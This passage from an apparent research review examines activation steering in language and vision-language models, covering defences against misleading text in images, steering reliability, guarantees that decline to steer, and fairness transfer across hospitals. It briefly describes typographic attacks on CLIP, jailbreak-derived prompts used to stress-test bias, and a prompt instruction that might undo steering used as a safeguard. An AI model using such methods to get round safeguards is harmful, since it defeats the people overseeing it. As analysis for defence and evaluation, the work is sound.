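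The abstract reports an accuracy loss of up to 1% on ordinary images. That matches the average loss, but in the worst case, the largest model lost 3.3 points. A variant that blocks a head only when its output is unusually large for an ordinary image reduced this loss to 0.4 points and the average loss to 0.2. The variant also protected less against misleading images, with average accuracy on Disentangling falling from 82.4% to 76.8%.

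The researchers selected heads using data only loosely related to most of the tests. The clarity score needs neither labels nor images with added text. For text attribution, the researchers tuned a cut-off on a small set of synthetic attacks. Neither method used the photographs of sticky notes. The edited ImageNet collection is a weaker test of generalisation because the researchers scored the heads on ImageNet's validation images, which probably include the originals of the edited photographs. They also tuned the variant's threshold on half of the edited collection before testing it on held-out data.

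As a control, Liu and colleagues also blocked 20 random sets of heads in each model. On attacked ImageNet photographs, the average effect ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9, depending on the model. Blocking the heads chosen by clarity gained 12.8 to 23.3 points and beat the best random set in every model, though by only 0.2 points in the largest. This is good evidence that the selected heads matter, even though Wang and Veitch found in a language model that the best edit to random heads could match an edit to selected ones.

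The evidence about what these heads represent is weaker. Scrambled letters produced almost the same ranking of heads as real words, so the text attribution score responds to the look of writing rather than its meaning. In the smallest model, a blank border gave a ranking that predicted the effect of blocking each head about as well as the ranking from text did. A simpler ranking based on gradients, which used no dictionary of features, did as well as text attribution or better. The defence may therefore work without the detailed explanation that accompanies it.

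Blocking these heads could also make CLIP worse at reading text that is correct and useful. For example, a blind user may want to know what a medicine label says, and most name badges carry the right job title. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk but did not measure it, and testing how accurately CLIP names objects would not reveal it.

The effect was much smaller in models that answer in words. Blocking selected heads in Gemma 3's image encoder raised its accuracy on questions about attacked images by about one point, and blocking random heads from the same layers worked equally well except on the hardest questions. Qwen3-VL improved modestly and InternVL3.5 did not improve. Both CLIP defences were tested only against fixed attacks, and defences tested this way often weaken against attackers who adapt. The two studies therefore show that CLIP stays correct more often on new images with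 a familiar kind of misleading text, but they do not show that it is robust to misleading images in general.

### How much a defence against text covers

To see what else can mislead CLIP, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, searched for mistakes without deciding in advance what would cause them. They trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP's last layer and estimated how much each feature contributed to the similarity between an image and a caption:

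contribution ≈ activation × rate at which similarity changes with activation

A feature with an activation of 2, where each unit adds 0.03 to the similarity, contributes about 0.06. For each class in ImageNet, the researchers recorded how much each feature usually contributes. They then examined images of other things that CLIP nevertheless matched strongly to the class name, and flagged any feature whose contribution was more than three standard deviations above its usual level. After reviewing the flagged features by hand, they had a list of over 220 failure cases:

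| Source of the mistake | Cases |
|---|---|
| Compound names, such as "Egyptian cat" | 78 |
| Words with several meanings, such as "crane" | 76 |
| Spurious correlations | 57 |
| Written text in the image | 21 |

Written text accounts for 9% of these cases, so even a perfect defence against it would leave the other 211 unchanged. Blocking heads in CLIP's image encoder cannot resolve the ambiguity of a caption such as "crane", which can mean the bird or the machine.

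The 9% is a share of the kinds of mistake found in one CLIP model on a fifth of ImageNet's training images, not an estimate of how often each kind occurs in use. An attacker could make a rare kind common by exploiting it. The list is also incomplete, because the search could find only mistakes that involved a feature the autoencoder had isolated. Still, it suggests that a model's robustness to one known failure is little evidence of how many failures it has in total.

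Dreyer and colleagues also found and repaired a spurious correlation in a medical version of CLIP. They trained a linear classifier on the model's embeddings to detect melanoma, a skin cancer. One influential feature responded to a red hue, which made the classifier less likely to label a lesion as melanoma. When the researchers added red to the images, the classifier's accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while its accuracy on all other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. The classifier could therefore miss many more melanomas at a hospital whose camera or lighting gave images a red tint.

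The researchers added random variation to the embeddings along the direction for red, which made that direction less useful for prediction, and then retrained the classifier. Adding red to the images now reduced accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 points instead of 20.6. The study did not test changes other than redness, and the fix required retraining the classifier, which steering is meant to avoid.

### Images that look the same but receive different answers

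Models can also change their answers when nobody is trying to mislead them. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) slightly altered images, such as by shifting the exposure or recompressing the file, and asked models the same questions again. On science questions that need several steps of reasoning, exposure shifts changed 9.6% of answers for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 21.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 47.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 62.4% for Gemma 3 12B. The researchers tried up to 15 random shifts for each question, so a single shift would change fewer answers than these figures suggest.

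Their method, Flip-Direction Steering, starts from pairs of original and altered images that received different answers. For each pair, it subtracts the model's representation of the original from that of the altered version, just before the answer begins. A standard matrix calculation, singular value decomposition, then finds the eight directions that best summarise these differences. While the model writes an answer to a new image, the method shrinks the part of the representation that lies along them:

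h' = h − α U Uᵀ h

The columns of U are the eight directions. Setting α = 1 removes this part completely, as in erasure by projection, and setting α = 0.5 removes half of it.

Steering every token would disturb answers that were already stable, so the method starts steering only when the two most likely next tokens differ in probability by less than 0.3, and stops when the difference exceeds 0.7. Jung and colleagues compared the text that models generated for original and altered images. The difference in probability between the top two tokens was below 0.3 at 93.0% of the points where the predictions diverged, compared with 11.7% of other points. But divergence was so rare that the predictions had not diverged at about four in five of the points below 0.3.

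The researchers tested Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3 12B on science questions, robot scenes and medical images, altering the images in each domain in three ways. Their main score is the harmonic mean of three percentages: how often the model keeps its original answer on unaltered images, how often it keeps that answer on altered images that had not flipped it, and how often it returns to that answer on altered images that had. Flip-Direction Steering scored highest in all 18 combinations of model, domain and alteration, beating the strongest alternative by an average of 2.8 points. It restored between 44% and 67% of the flipped answers.

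It also changed 6% to 30% of the answers on unaltered images. Whether it makes a model more consistent overall therefore depends on how common flips are. Let q be the share of altered images that would flip the answer, F the share of flips that steering reverses, and N the share of stable answers that it preserves. Steering helps only if

qF > (1 − q)(1 − N).

| Model and images | N | F | Steering helps if flips exceed |
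|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, robot scenes, exposure | 93.2% | 67.3% | 9% |
| Qwen3-VL, medical images, blur | 81.5% | 44.7% | 29% |
| Gemma 3, science questions, exposure | 69.1% | 50.0% | 38% |

The published flip rates cannot show whether ordinary images exceed these thresholds, because the researchers tried many altered versions of each image until one flipped the answer.

A restored answer is also not necessarily correct. Jung and colleagues measure consistency, so they count a recovery whenever the model returns to its original answer, even if that answer was wrong. In the comparison between models, Gemma 3 answered only 47.8% of the original science questions correctly.

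The method needs separate calibration for each model, dataset and kind of change, and was tested on new images with a known kind of change. To test transfer, the researchers applied directions from one setting to another, but kept the layer and strength tuned for the new setting. In twelve transfers between datasets, the score fell by 0.1 to 6.8 points, and in six of them it fell below that of the strongest alternative method. Using directions from a contrast change on rotated images from the same medical dataset lowered Qwen's score from 70.7 to 60.9.

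The directions seem to matter. When Jung and colleagues computed them from altered images that had not flipped the answer, Gemma's score fell from 73.4 to 61.5 on robot scenes and from 70.0 to 67.9 on medical images. But they report that rounding differences as small as one part in a million in the directions can change the score by several points. Many of the method's leads are no larger than that, so its consistent first place is better evidence than the size of any one lead. The study shows that these directions influence whether answers flip, and that steering partly restores consistency under changes it has been calibrated for.

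### A robot that reasons less often with a new camera

*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode et al., 2026) applied steering to a robot that follows directions such as "go down the stairs and turn right". The robot used AwareVLN, a vision-language model that can either choose its next movement directly or write out reasoning first. In simulation, with the type of camera used in training, the model wrote out reasoning for 12% of its decisions. With a fisheye camera mounted lower, this fell to 3%.

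To restore the reasoning, the researchers computed a fixed steering vector, the average representation when the model reasoned minus the average when it acted directly. They added it at one layer as the model produced its first token, and compared it with random vectors on 306 decisions with the fisheye camera:

| Steering strength α | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning vector | 20% | 55% | 90% | 100% |
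| Random vector | 3.0% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 1.6% |

The comparison with random vectors shows that the direction of the edit caused the increase, not disturbance alone. This is the clearest evidence in any of these studies that changing a representation changes a chosen behaviour. But the table reports only how often the model reasoned, and a robot that reasons at every step can still choose the wrong action.

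The success rates come from more than 40 trials with a real robot, in 8 places and with 12 instructions. The robot started each trial without steering, and an operator switched steering on if the robot committed to a wrong choice or got stuck in a loop. The robot succeeded in 37.2% of trials without steering, and in 74.4% when recoveries after the operator stepped in are included. It recovered from 59.3% of its failures. These percentages match 43 trials with 16 unaided successes and 27 failures, 16 of which were recovered. With so few failures, the 95% interval for the recovery rate runs from about 41% to 75%.

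Computing the vector in simulation with one camera and using it on a real robot with another is a more demanding test of transfer than most steering studies attempt. But steering was used only after a failure, and every unaided success counted towards the final figure, so steering could not lower the success rate. The trials therefore could not show whether it would have spoiled a run that was going well.

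Makowski and colleagues report no trials in which the robot had a second chance without steering. If a second attempt had succeeded as often as the first, about 10 of the 27 failures would have become successes, and the overall success rate would have been about 61%. A second attempt could succeed less often than the first, because the failures probably include the harder routes, or more often, because the robot had already covered part of the way. The trials therefore suggest that steering helped but cannot show by how much. They also depended on an operator who could see that the robot had gone wrong, which a blind user cannot easily check.

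## Experiments on when steering fails or does not transfer

The robot's operator switched steering on only after seeing a failure, and Makowski and colleagues leave automatic triggering to future research. Without an operator, steering has to work on every input, or someone has to know in advance where it will fail. Most research on when steering fails uses text-only language models.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

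Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, carried out the first systematic test. They took 40 datasets of questions with two possible answers, most of them about a single trait, such as a preference for immediate rewards. For each dataset they computed a steering vector by subtracting averages. They then added it at one layer of Llama 2 7B or Qwen 1.5 14B, at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured

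m = score of the wanted answer − score of the other answer,

where the scores are the raw outputs that the model converts into probabilities. If m falls as the strength rises, steering has the opposite of its intended effect.

The effect of steering varied widely between inputs for every trait, and in several datasets steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the inputs. Distribution shift cannot explain this, because the test questions came from the same datasets as the questions used to compute the steering vectors.

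Earlier studies had mostly reported averages, which can hide such reversals. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gives the wanted answer whenever m is above zero:

| Questions | m before steering | Change | m after steering | Wanted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −1 | +3 | +2 | Gained |
| 2 | +3 | −1 | +2 | Kept |
| 2 | +0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | Lost |

The average change is +1.4, and the number of wanted answers rises from four to eight. But steering moved four questions in the wrong direction and turned two wanted answers into unwanted ones. The share of reversed effects is larger than the share of answers made worse, so the figures from Tan and colleagues are not error rates.

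*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) reports an experiment that counted answers instead of comparing scores. Steering a language model to abstain from answering questions about songs, movies and other entities raised the number of abstentions from 132 to 316 out of 400. But the steered model answered 13 of the 132 questions on which it had abstained before. A developer who relied on steering as a safeguard would have lost about a tenth of the model's original abstentions.

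Some of the variation that Tan and colleagues found comes from the format of the questions. For one trait, steering worked better when the wanted answer was labeled "B", and for another when it was labeled "A". Balancing the labels when computing the vectors did not prevent this. In many datasets, most of the variation remained unexplained.

To test transfer, they added text to the prompts that told the model to show more or less of the trait. Steering mostly worked well on the same datasets with the new prompts as with the original ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. However, the effects were weaker on average, which a rank correlation does not measure. For several traits, steering transferred poorly. It also tended to transfer worse when the added text changed the unsteered model's behaviour more, although this relationship was weak. This matters because people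 usually steer a model towards something it does not normally do.

### Training examples that disagree

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of unreliable steering in the examples used to compute the vector. They collected representations from Llama 2 7B on 36 datasets, using seven types of prompt that differed in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples or the answer itself. Vectors from all seven types increased m on average, and none was clearly best. About a third of the test inputs moved the wrong way, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

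Steering vectors for the same trait, built from different prompt types, had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Some were almost at right angles but still performed about equally well. The differences did not come from the random choice of examples, because repeated samples of 200 or more examples from the same prompt type gave nearly identical vectors. Collecting more of the same data would therefore not have made steering more reliable.

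A better predictor of reliability was how well the individual training differences agreed in direction with their average. Two sets of four differences can give exactly the same steering vector:

| | Differences between wanted and unwanted answers | Average | Mean cosine similarity to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | (1, 0.2), (1, −0.2), (1, 0.2), (1, −0.2) | (1, 0) | 0.98 |
| Scattered | (3, 1), (3, −1), (−1, 2), (−1, −2) | (1, 0) | 0.25 |

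In the scattered set, two of the four pairs differ in the opposite direction to the vector, so adding it moves them away from the wanted answer. Datasets with higher agreement had larger effects and fewer reversals, and so did datasets whose representations of wanted and unwanted answers overlapped less along the steering direction.

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis on the same experiments, Braun (2025) concludes that a fixed vector is too simple for traits that the model represents nonlinearly. The data fit that explanation, but they would also fit Tan and colleagues' suggestion that a dataset mixes several behaviours that the model treats as separate.

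### Other methods and more models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three other steering methods on up to 36 language models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. DoLa aims to make answers more factual by favouring words whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last layer. Function vectors and task vectors each compress several worked examples of a task into one vector. Inserting that vector should make the model perform the task without seeing the examples.

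DoLa's inventors had reported results only for the first generation of Llama models. Da Silva and colleagues tried it on ten models, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and FACTOR, where the model has to pick the true continuation of a news text:

| Model | TruthfulQA | FACTOR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26% → 32% | 58% → 63% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23% → 26% | 51% → 48% |
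| Llama 2 7B | 29% → 29% | 72% → 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32% → 32% | 76% → 76% |
| Mistral 7B | 32% → 32% | 76% → 76% |
| OLMo 7B | 25% → 25% | 67% → 67% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% → 35% | 85% → 86% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39% → 37% | 69% → 68% |
| Llama 2 70B | 37% → 34% | 83% → 82% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44% → 39% | 82% → 82% |

Only the original model gained on both tests, even though the table shows each model at the best settings the researchers found. Part of the original gain came from a scoring error. DoLa's inventors had reported that Llama 1 rose from 41% to 64% on a second TruthfulQA score, but a correct calculation gives 52%. DoLa assumes that factual knowledge builds up gradually across layers. In the models Da Silva and colleagues examined, the probabilities of right and wrong answers rose sharply at the same layer, so comparing the last layer with an earlier one revealed little about which answer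 was right.

The researchers tested function vectors and task vectors on 11 simple tasks, such as naming antonyms, giving a country's capital and translating between English and four other languages. The results varied greatly between model families and sizes, even though the researchers had searched every layer for the best place to insert the vector. Tan and colleagues had found more consistency, since steering mostly worked well in Qwen on the datasets where it worked well in Llama. But they compared only two models and used a different method. Success in one model family is therefore weak evidence that the same method will work in another.

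### Predicting whether steering will work

If failures follow a pattern, a developer could predict them and steer only where success is likely. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* tests several predictors on 38 datasets and six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The best was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (variance of wanted answers + variance of unwanted answers)

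Here v is the steering vector, and each variance is the sum over all dimensions of the representation. If v has length 2 and each variance is 1, the ratio is 2²/(1 + 1) = 2. If each variance is 8, the ratio drops to 2²/(8 + 8) = 0.25, because the same difference between the averages is small compared with the spread.

The ratio's correlation with the average steering effect ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 in individual models and was 0.76 across all six, which corresponds to 58% of the variation in the effect. In artificial data with a known true direction, the ratio closely tracked the computed vector's closeness to that direction, which suggests that steering often fails because the examples yield the wrong vector. Calculating the ratio takes little compute and would let a developer rule out datasets where steering is likely to fail. However, it predicts only the average effect for a whole dataset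 and cannot identify which inputs steering will shift in the wrong direction. The evidence is also correlational and comes only from multiple-choice questions.

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* predicts the outcomes of individual steering attempts. The researchers steered three small language models towards 150 concepts, such as using emojis or writing as a caring peer, on 50 prompts and at many strengths. A language model judged each of the 1.4 million answers, counting it as a success if it showed the concept and still responded coherently to the prompt. Between 11% and 23% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and the kind of steering vector. These averages include strengths that were much too low or too high, but the success rate across all concepts was low at every strength.

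The steered model generates a few tokens, then the predictor passes the same tokens through the unsteered model and compares the two sets of representations across layers. An ensemble of decision trees uses this comparison to predict whether the steering will be too weak, successful or too strong. For vectors computed by subtracting averages, the F1 score averaged over the three outcomes was about 0.8 for new prompts with familiar concepts and 0.72 for unfamiliar concepts. The predictor recognised at least 87% of the attempts that were too strong. Its most common mistake was to classify successful attempts as too weak, which it did for 20% to 37% of them. If a system declines to steer when in doubt, this mistake only causes it to skip steering that would have worked.

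When successes are rare, many of the attempts that even a good predictor accepts will fail. Suppose 200 of 1,000 attempts would succeed, and a predictor accepts 130 of those along with 80 of the 800 that would fail. It blocks 90% of the failures, but 80 of the 210 attempts it accepts, or 38%, fail.

Predictors can also lose accuracy under distribution shift. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a probe predicted whether a language model's answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.72 on the data used to choose its layer, but only 0.61 on a separate test set. The researchers attribute most of the drop to a change in temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are. Fixed linear steering failed to correct the wrong answers, although the same code could steer the model to refuse requests. A system that can detect a likely error may therefore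 have to withhold the answer rather than correct it.

### Rules that decline to steer

Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, attach a guarantee to such a rule. Their method, MERA, trains a linear probe w·h to predict a language model's error from its representation h. If the predicted error is above a threshold α, the method makes the smallest change that brings it down to α:

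h' = h − ((w·h − α) / ‖w‖²) w

For example, if the predicted error is 0.7, the threshold is 0.4 and ‖w‖² is 0.25, the method subtracts 1.2 times w. If the predicted error is below 0.4, the method changes nothing.

The guarantee comes from a second step. Hedström and colleagues try K thresholds on N labelled questions and use the best one only if it raises accuracy by more than

√( log(2K/δ) / (2N) ).

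If no threshold passes, the model runs without steering. With ten thresholds, 1,000 questions and δ = 0.01, accuracy has to rise by at least 6.2 percentage points for a threshold to pass. The theorem guarantees a real improvement with 99% confidence, provided that new questions come from the same distribution. The formula is Hoeffding's inequality for a quantity with a range of 1, but steering can change the score on one question by −1, 0 or +1, a range of 2. In the worst case, the required rise is therefore twice as large, about 12 points. If steering changes few answers, the smaller rise may be enough.

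The experiments covered six small language models, five datasets and two ways of reading the answer, or 60 combinations. Accuracy rose in 24, stayed the same in 34 and fell very slightly in two. Steering with a fixed vector sometimes caused large losses on the same tasks, so the method's caution was worthwhile. But its guarantee covers only average accuracy. Some correct answers still became wrong, and one group could lose accuracy while another gained. Hedström and colleagues suggest the method could be used for fairness, which would mean calibrating it on a measure such as the equalized odds gap.

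A guarantee about the attempts that a rule accepts can require it to decline most of them. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves a minimum for any rule of this kind. If every failure counts as a loss of 1, then

share declined ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α),

where μ is the failure rate without declining and α is now the permitted failure rate among accepted attempts. At the highest success rate in the emoji experiments, 77 of 100 attempts fail. A rule that accepts all 23 successes can add at most two failures before more than 10% of the accepted attempts fail, so it must decline at least 74% of the time. This holds even for a perfect predictor. If a third of inputs move the wrong way and the permitted share is 5%, the rule has to decline at least 30% of them.

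The closest example with a model that takes images comes from robotics. Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, steer a robot's vision-language-action model by rewording its instructions, without touching its representations. A second model looks at the first camera image and the task, and scores how much the rewording should help. To set the cut-off, they collect cases in which rewording made the robot less successful, and choose the score that only a share α of these cases exceeds. If new situations come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, then

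probability of steering, given that steering would do harm ≤ α.

The same kind of calibration would work for a steering vector, because the proof does not depend on how the model is steered. Jeong and colleagues covered new scenes by calibrating on held-out changes of objects, viewpoint and wording, so a developer needs examples of the new conditions before the guarantee applies to them.

The bound also does not determine how often steering does harm when the robot uses it. Suppose steering would do harm in 50 of 100 situations, and the rule accepts steering in 10% of those 50 and 20% of the other 50. The robot then steers 15 times and does worse in five of them, although the rule meets its 10% bound.

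A conditional guarantee is therefore feasible, but it ensures only that steering will rarely make things worse. Without steering, Jeong's robot follows the original instruction, which is a reasonable default, but the blind user's assistant reverts to the stereotypes that steering was meant to correct. The assistant could withhold its answer instead, but doing so more often for female doctors than for male ones would also be unfair.

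### Recovery while the model writes

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues found in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) that a model can sometimes undo the effect of steering partway through an answer. They asked language models to explain everyday topics while boosting an unrelated sparse autoencoder feature at every token. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain probability while boosting a feature for body positions. The model wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again with a mostly sensible explanation.

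The model restarted and improved in this way in 3.8% of 4,877 steered trials, compared with under 1% for four smaller models. Without steering, none of 7,892 trials contained a restart. The researchers could not tell whether size, design or training caused the difference. They counted only restarts that the model announced, so they may have missed silent recoveries.

The model seems to detect that it is off topic mostly from its own text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model an off-topic opening, it restarted more often than the steered model did. It is less clear why the model then stays on topic. Under the same steering, the rest of the answer improved about twice as much after a natural restart as after the researchers inserted on-topic text of the same length. Switching off 26 features associated with self-correction cut the number of restarts by a quarter, while switching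 off random features did not reduce it.

This kind of recovery is too rare to explain most steering failures, and it cannot explain the reversals found by Tan and colleagues because they measured only a single answer token. It matters more for long answers, where an edit that works on the first sentence may not last. Adding an instruction to get back on track raised the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 31.7%. Someone who controls the prompt might therefore be able to weaken steering used as a safeguard, although the experiment used distracting features and did not test this.

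### Layers that correct the edit

Later layers may also counteract an edit before the model writes anything. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) rotated a language model's representation away from its natural value in small steps, passed each version through several layers and measured how far apart neighbouring versions ended up. Near the natural value, the layers shrank small disturbances, bringing neighbouring versions closer together. Between the natural values of two different texts, the researchers found a barrier where neighbouring versions spread apart. They call the regions between such barriers basins. Artificial representations with the same averages and covariances as natural ones behaved differently at first, but became more like natural ones as they passed through more layers.

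*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) also found that small disturbances had little effect. Pushing along the direction of a single concept had more effect than pushing equally far along a mixture of two, as one would expect if error correction protects real concepts and suppresses noise.

On this account, steering succeeds when it pushes a representation over a barrier into the next basin. Suppose the barrier is 3 units away for one input and 5 for another. A push of 4 units moves the first into the next basin, but later layers largely undo the push on the second. A push of 6 units moves both, but may carry the first past the intended basin. A fixed strength can therefore fail on some inputs even if the direction is right, which would help explain why success rates in the emoji experiments rose and then fell as the strength increased.

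Finlayson and colleagues tested the idea by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese, with a strength chosen for each token so that its representation landed in the nearest basin. They had computed the vector from Wikipedia and tested it on new Wikipedia text and other web pages:

| How they chose the strength | Chinese output, Wikipedia | Chinese output, other pages |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, without tuning | 59.2% | 58.6% |
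| Fixed, tuned on Wikipedia | 68.1% | 74.8% |
| For each token, from the basins | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| For each token, knowing the outcome | 79.1% | 82.4% |

Choosing the strength from the basins helped more on the unfamiliar pages, so the basins seem to capture something that transfers better than a tuned constant. The gain over the tuned strength is only one to three points, though. The theory explains why steering can be too weak or too strong, but it does little to explain why some inputs move the wrong way. Scattered training differences explain that better.

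### How far this applies to models that take images

LLaVA passes its visual tokens through an ordinary language model, so there is good reason to expect the same problems when someone steers that part. Steering CLIP's final embedding is different. If h is an image embedding and a and b are two caption embeddings, adding αv changes the comparison between the captions to

(h + αv)·(a − b) = h·(a − b) + αv·(a − b).

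The last term is the same for every image. A fixed vector therefore pushes every image towards the same caption, and no later layers can correct this. The push can make a correct answer wrong if the image was already close to the decision boundary. Edits inside CLIP's image encoder pass through later layers, so this argument does not apply to them.

There is little direct evidence from vision-language models. *Line of Sight* (2025) reports that adding a difference-of-means vector to a model's image tokens could make the model describe one kind of object as another, but that vectors derived from text were ineffective. A steering vector derived from text may therefore fail for the same concept in images, even within one model.

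*SteerVLM* (2025) describes a small trained network that steers a vision-language model and includes a test with reworded prompts for three randomly chosen steering targets. The test could easily miss sensitivity to wording, because if a fifth of all targets were sensitive, a random sample of three would include none of them about half the time.

*Dr. No* (2026) addresses the side effects of steering every input equally. It steers vision-language models to abstain from questions they cannot answer from the image, but this may also make them refuse questions they could answer. One variant therefore measures the model's abstention features for each input and uses a smooth threshold to convert them into a steering strength, so that steering is weak when there is little sign that the question is unanswerable. The researchers calibrate this threshold on the data they used to find the features,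 and they give no bound on how often the model will wrongly refuse.

Nobody appears to have repeated the test by Tan and colleagues on a vision-language model, with dozens of concepts and a separate result for each image. The share of images for which steering shifts the model's output in the wrong direction is therefore unknown, including for fairness methods reported to lower average bias.

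## New populations and the design of a decisive test

Hospitals offer the best evidence on whether fairness carries over to new people. Several have published large collections of chest X-rays with the patients' age and sex, and two of these collections also record race. Researchers can correct a model's unfairness at one hospital and measure how much of it returns at another. The main studies of this kind change how a model is trained rather than steering it, so their results apply to steering only by analogy.

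### Fairness corrections at new hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 image classifiers on X-rays from Boston. They varied the diagnosis, the protected attribute, the training method and its settings. They defined the fairness gap as the difference between two groups in how often the model misses disease.

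In Boston, the standard classifiers' rates of missing an enlarged heart differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Two training methods, GroupDRO and DANN, closed this gap with little loss of accuracy. GroupDRO reweights patients by group. DANN trains the classifier against an adversary that is trained to predict the patient's group from the classifier's representations, which makes it the closest of these methods to erasure.

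The researchers then tested the same models on five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. For each of 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, they correlated the models' gaps in Boston with their gaps elsewhere. Models that were fairer in Boston were generally fairer elsewhere for fluid around the lungs and age, where the correlation was 0.98, but tended to be less fair elsewhere for collapsed lungs and the combination of sex and race, where it was −0.50. The correlation was negative in five combinations and below 0.5 in three more. Accuracy carried over to the new collections much better than fairness did. The results for race are less general because only one of the five new collections records it.

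A model can become unfair at a new site because the change affects one group more than another. One classifier, trained at Stanford to recognise X-rays with no disease, misclassified a larger share of ill patients as healthy in Boston than at Stanford. That share rose by 3.9 percentage points among women and 0.8 among men, which widened the gap between the sexes from 0.1 points to 3.2. Measurements at Stanford alone could not have revealed this, and a certificate computed there would not have covered it, because such certificates hold only for the population the data came from.

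The study also provides the best evidence for working on representations. Yang and colleagues froze each model and trained a linear probe to predict the protected attribute from its representations. In Boston, models had larger gaps when the probe predicted the attribute more accurately, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the five combinations they highlight. They then compared ways of choosing a model using only Boston data, across 42 combinations of new collection, diagnosis and attribute. Choosing the model whose representations least predicted the attribute gave smaller gaps at the new sites, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. DANN also had the smallest average gap of the six training methods.

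This result favours removing demographic information, but it is an average, so the gap at any particular hospital could be larger. The published p-value for the comparison, about 10⁻⁹³, is smaller than any rank test on two sets of 42 results could produce. It must come from comparing the 1,000 bootstrap resamples, and more resamples would have made it smaller. The chest-tube audit of linear erasure showed that a low probe score does not prove that the information has been removed.

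### Vision-language models in radiology

A vision-language model can learn from X-rays and their written reports without any disease labels, which might protect it from biases in such labels. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with CheXzero, a model trained in this way. On 666 X-rays from Stanford, CheXzero detected three conditions about as well as radiologists or better. But its rates of missed disease differed more between demographic groups than those of three radiologists who read the same images.

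On the Boston X-rays, CheXzero misclassified ill patients as healthy more often if they were female, Black or under 40, and more often still for combinations such as Black women. The rate differed by about 20 percentage points between women under 40 and women over 80. A linear probe on CheXzero's representations identified female patients with an AUROC of 0.92 and Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78, while the radiologists did little better than chance at identifying race.

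The researchers also examined 48 findings in a Spanish collection. The gap between the sexes exceeded 5 points for 31 of them, and the gap between the youngest adults and those over 80 exceeded 20 points for 45 findings. Chance probably explains some of the smaller gaps. The largest gap between the sexes, 24.1 points, comes from only 102 images, yet the published 95% interval runs from 22.5 to 26.0. With 51 men and 51 women, an interval for a gap of that size would extend at least 12 points either way. The age gaps are too large and too consistent for chance to explain most of them.

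Fine-tuning does not reliably solve the problem. *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification* (2025) finds that several kinds of fine-tuning improve accuracy but leave fairness problems. *FairLLaVA* (2026) reports more success with fine-tuning designed for fairness. On the Spanish collection, this method greatly reduced age and gender gaps in the quality of written X-ray reports, while overall quality stayed close to that of the best earlier model. The paper also warns against judging models by gaps alone, since several general-purpose models had small gaps only because their reports were poor for everyone.

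Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026), in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, found another possible obstacle to transfer. They trained image and text encoders on Spanish X-rays and tested them on a separate collection, OpenI. Probes could predict from the embeddings which part of OpenI's file structure an image came from, a rough stand-in for its source. The method that removed most of this information also reduced diagnostic accuracy the most. The study gives only point estimates for these results, and the file structure may not correspond to hospitals. But if embeddings do contain information about an image's source, a gender direction computed at one hospital could partly reflect that hospital's equipment or mix of patients.

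None of these studies shows that steering keeps a model fair at a new hospital. The experiments by Monteiro Paes, Lian, An, Ratzlaff and their colleagues used open models and existing image collections, so they did not test steering in a deployed product either. According to the review *The role of multimodality in clinical disease diagnosis*, most medical studies report only aggregate scores. Many of them therefore could not detect that a model had become unfair at a new hospital.

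### Certifying answers by sampling

An evaluator can bound how often a model gives biased answers without knowing anything about its representations. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2024) do this for language models in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*. They write sets of prompts that differ only in the group they mention, such as a request to complete a sentence about a profession, once for a man and once for a woman. They put the same randomly chosen text in front of every prompt in a set, and a bias detector compares the model's answers. After 50 independent draws of this text, a Clopper-Pearson interval bounds, with 95% confidence, the probability that a new draw will produce unbiased answers.

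The random text comes from one of three distributions. The first consists of meaningless strings of tokens. The second starts from a jailbreak, a prompt written to bypass a model's safety training, then mixes in pieces of other jailbreaks and changes some tokens. The third adds noise to the jailbreak's embedding. The table shows average results for 250 sentences about professions:

| Model | Unbiased, no added text | Unbiased, original jailbreak | Bounds for random mixtures of jailbreaks |
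|---|---|---|---|
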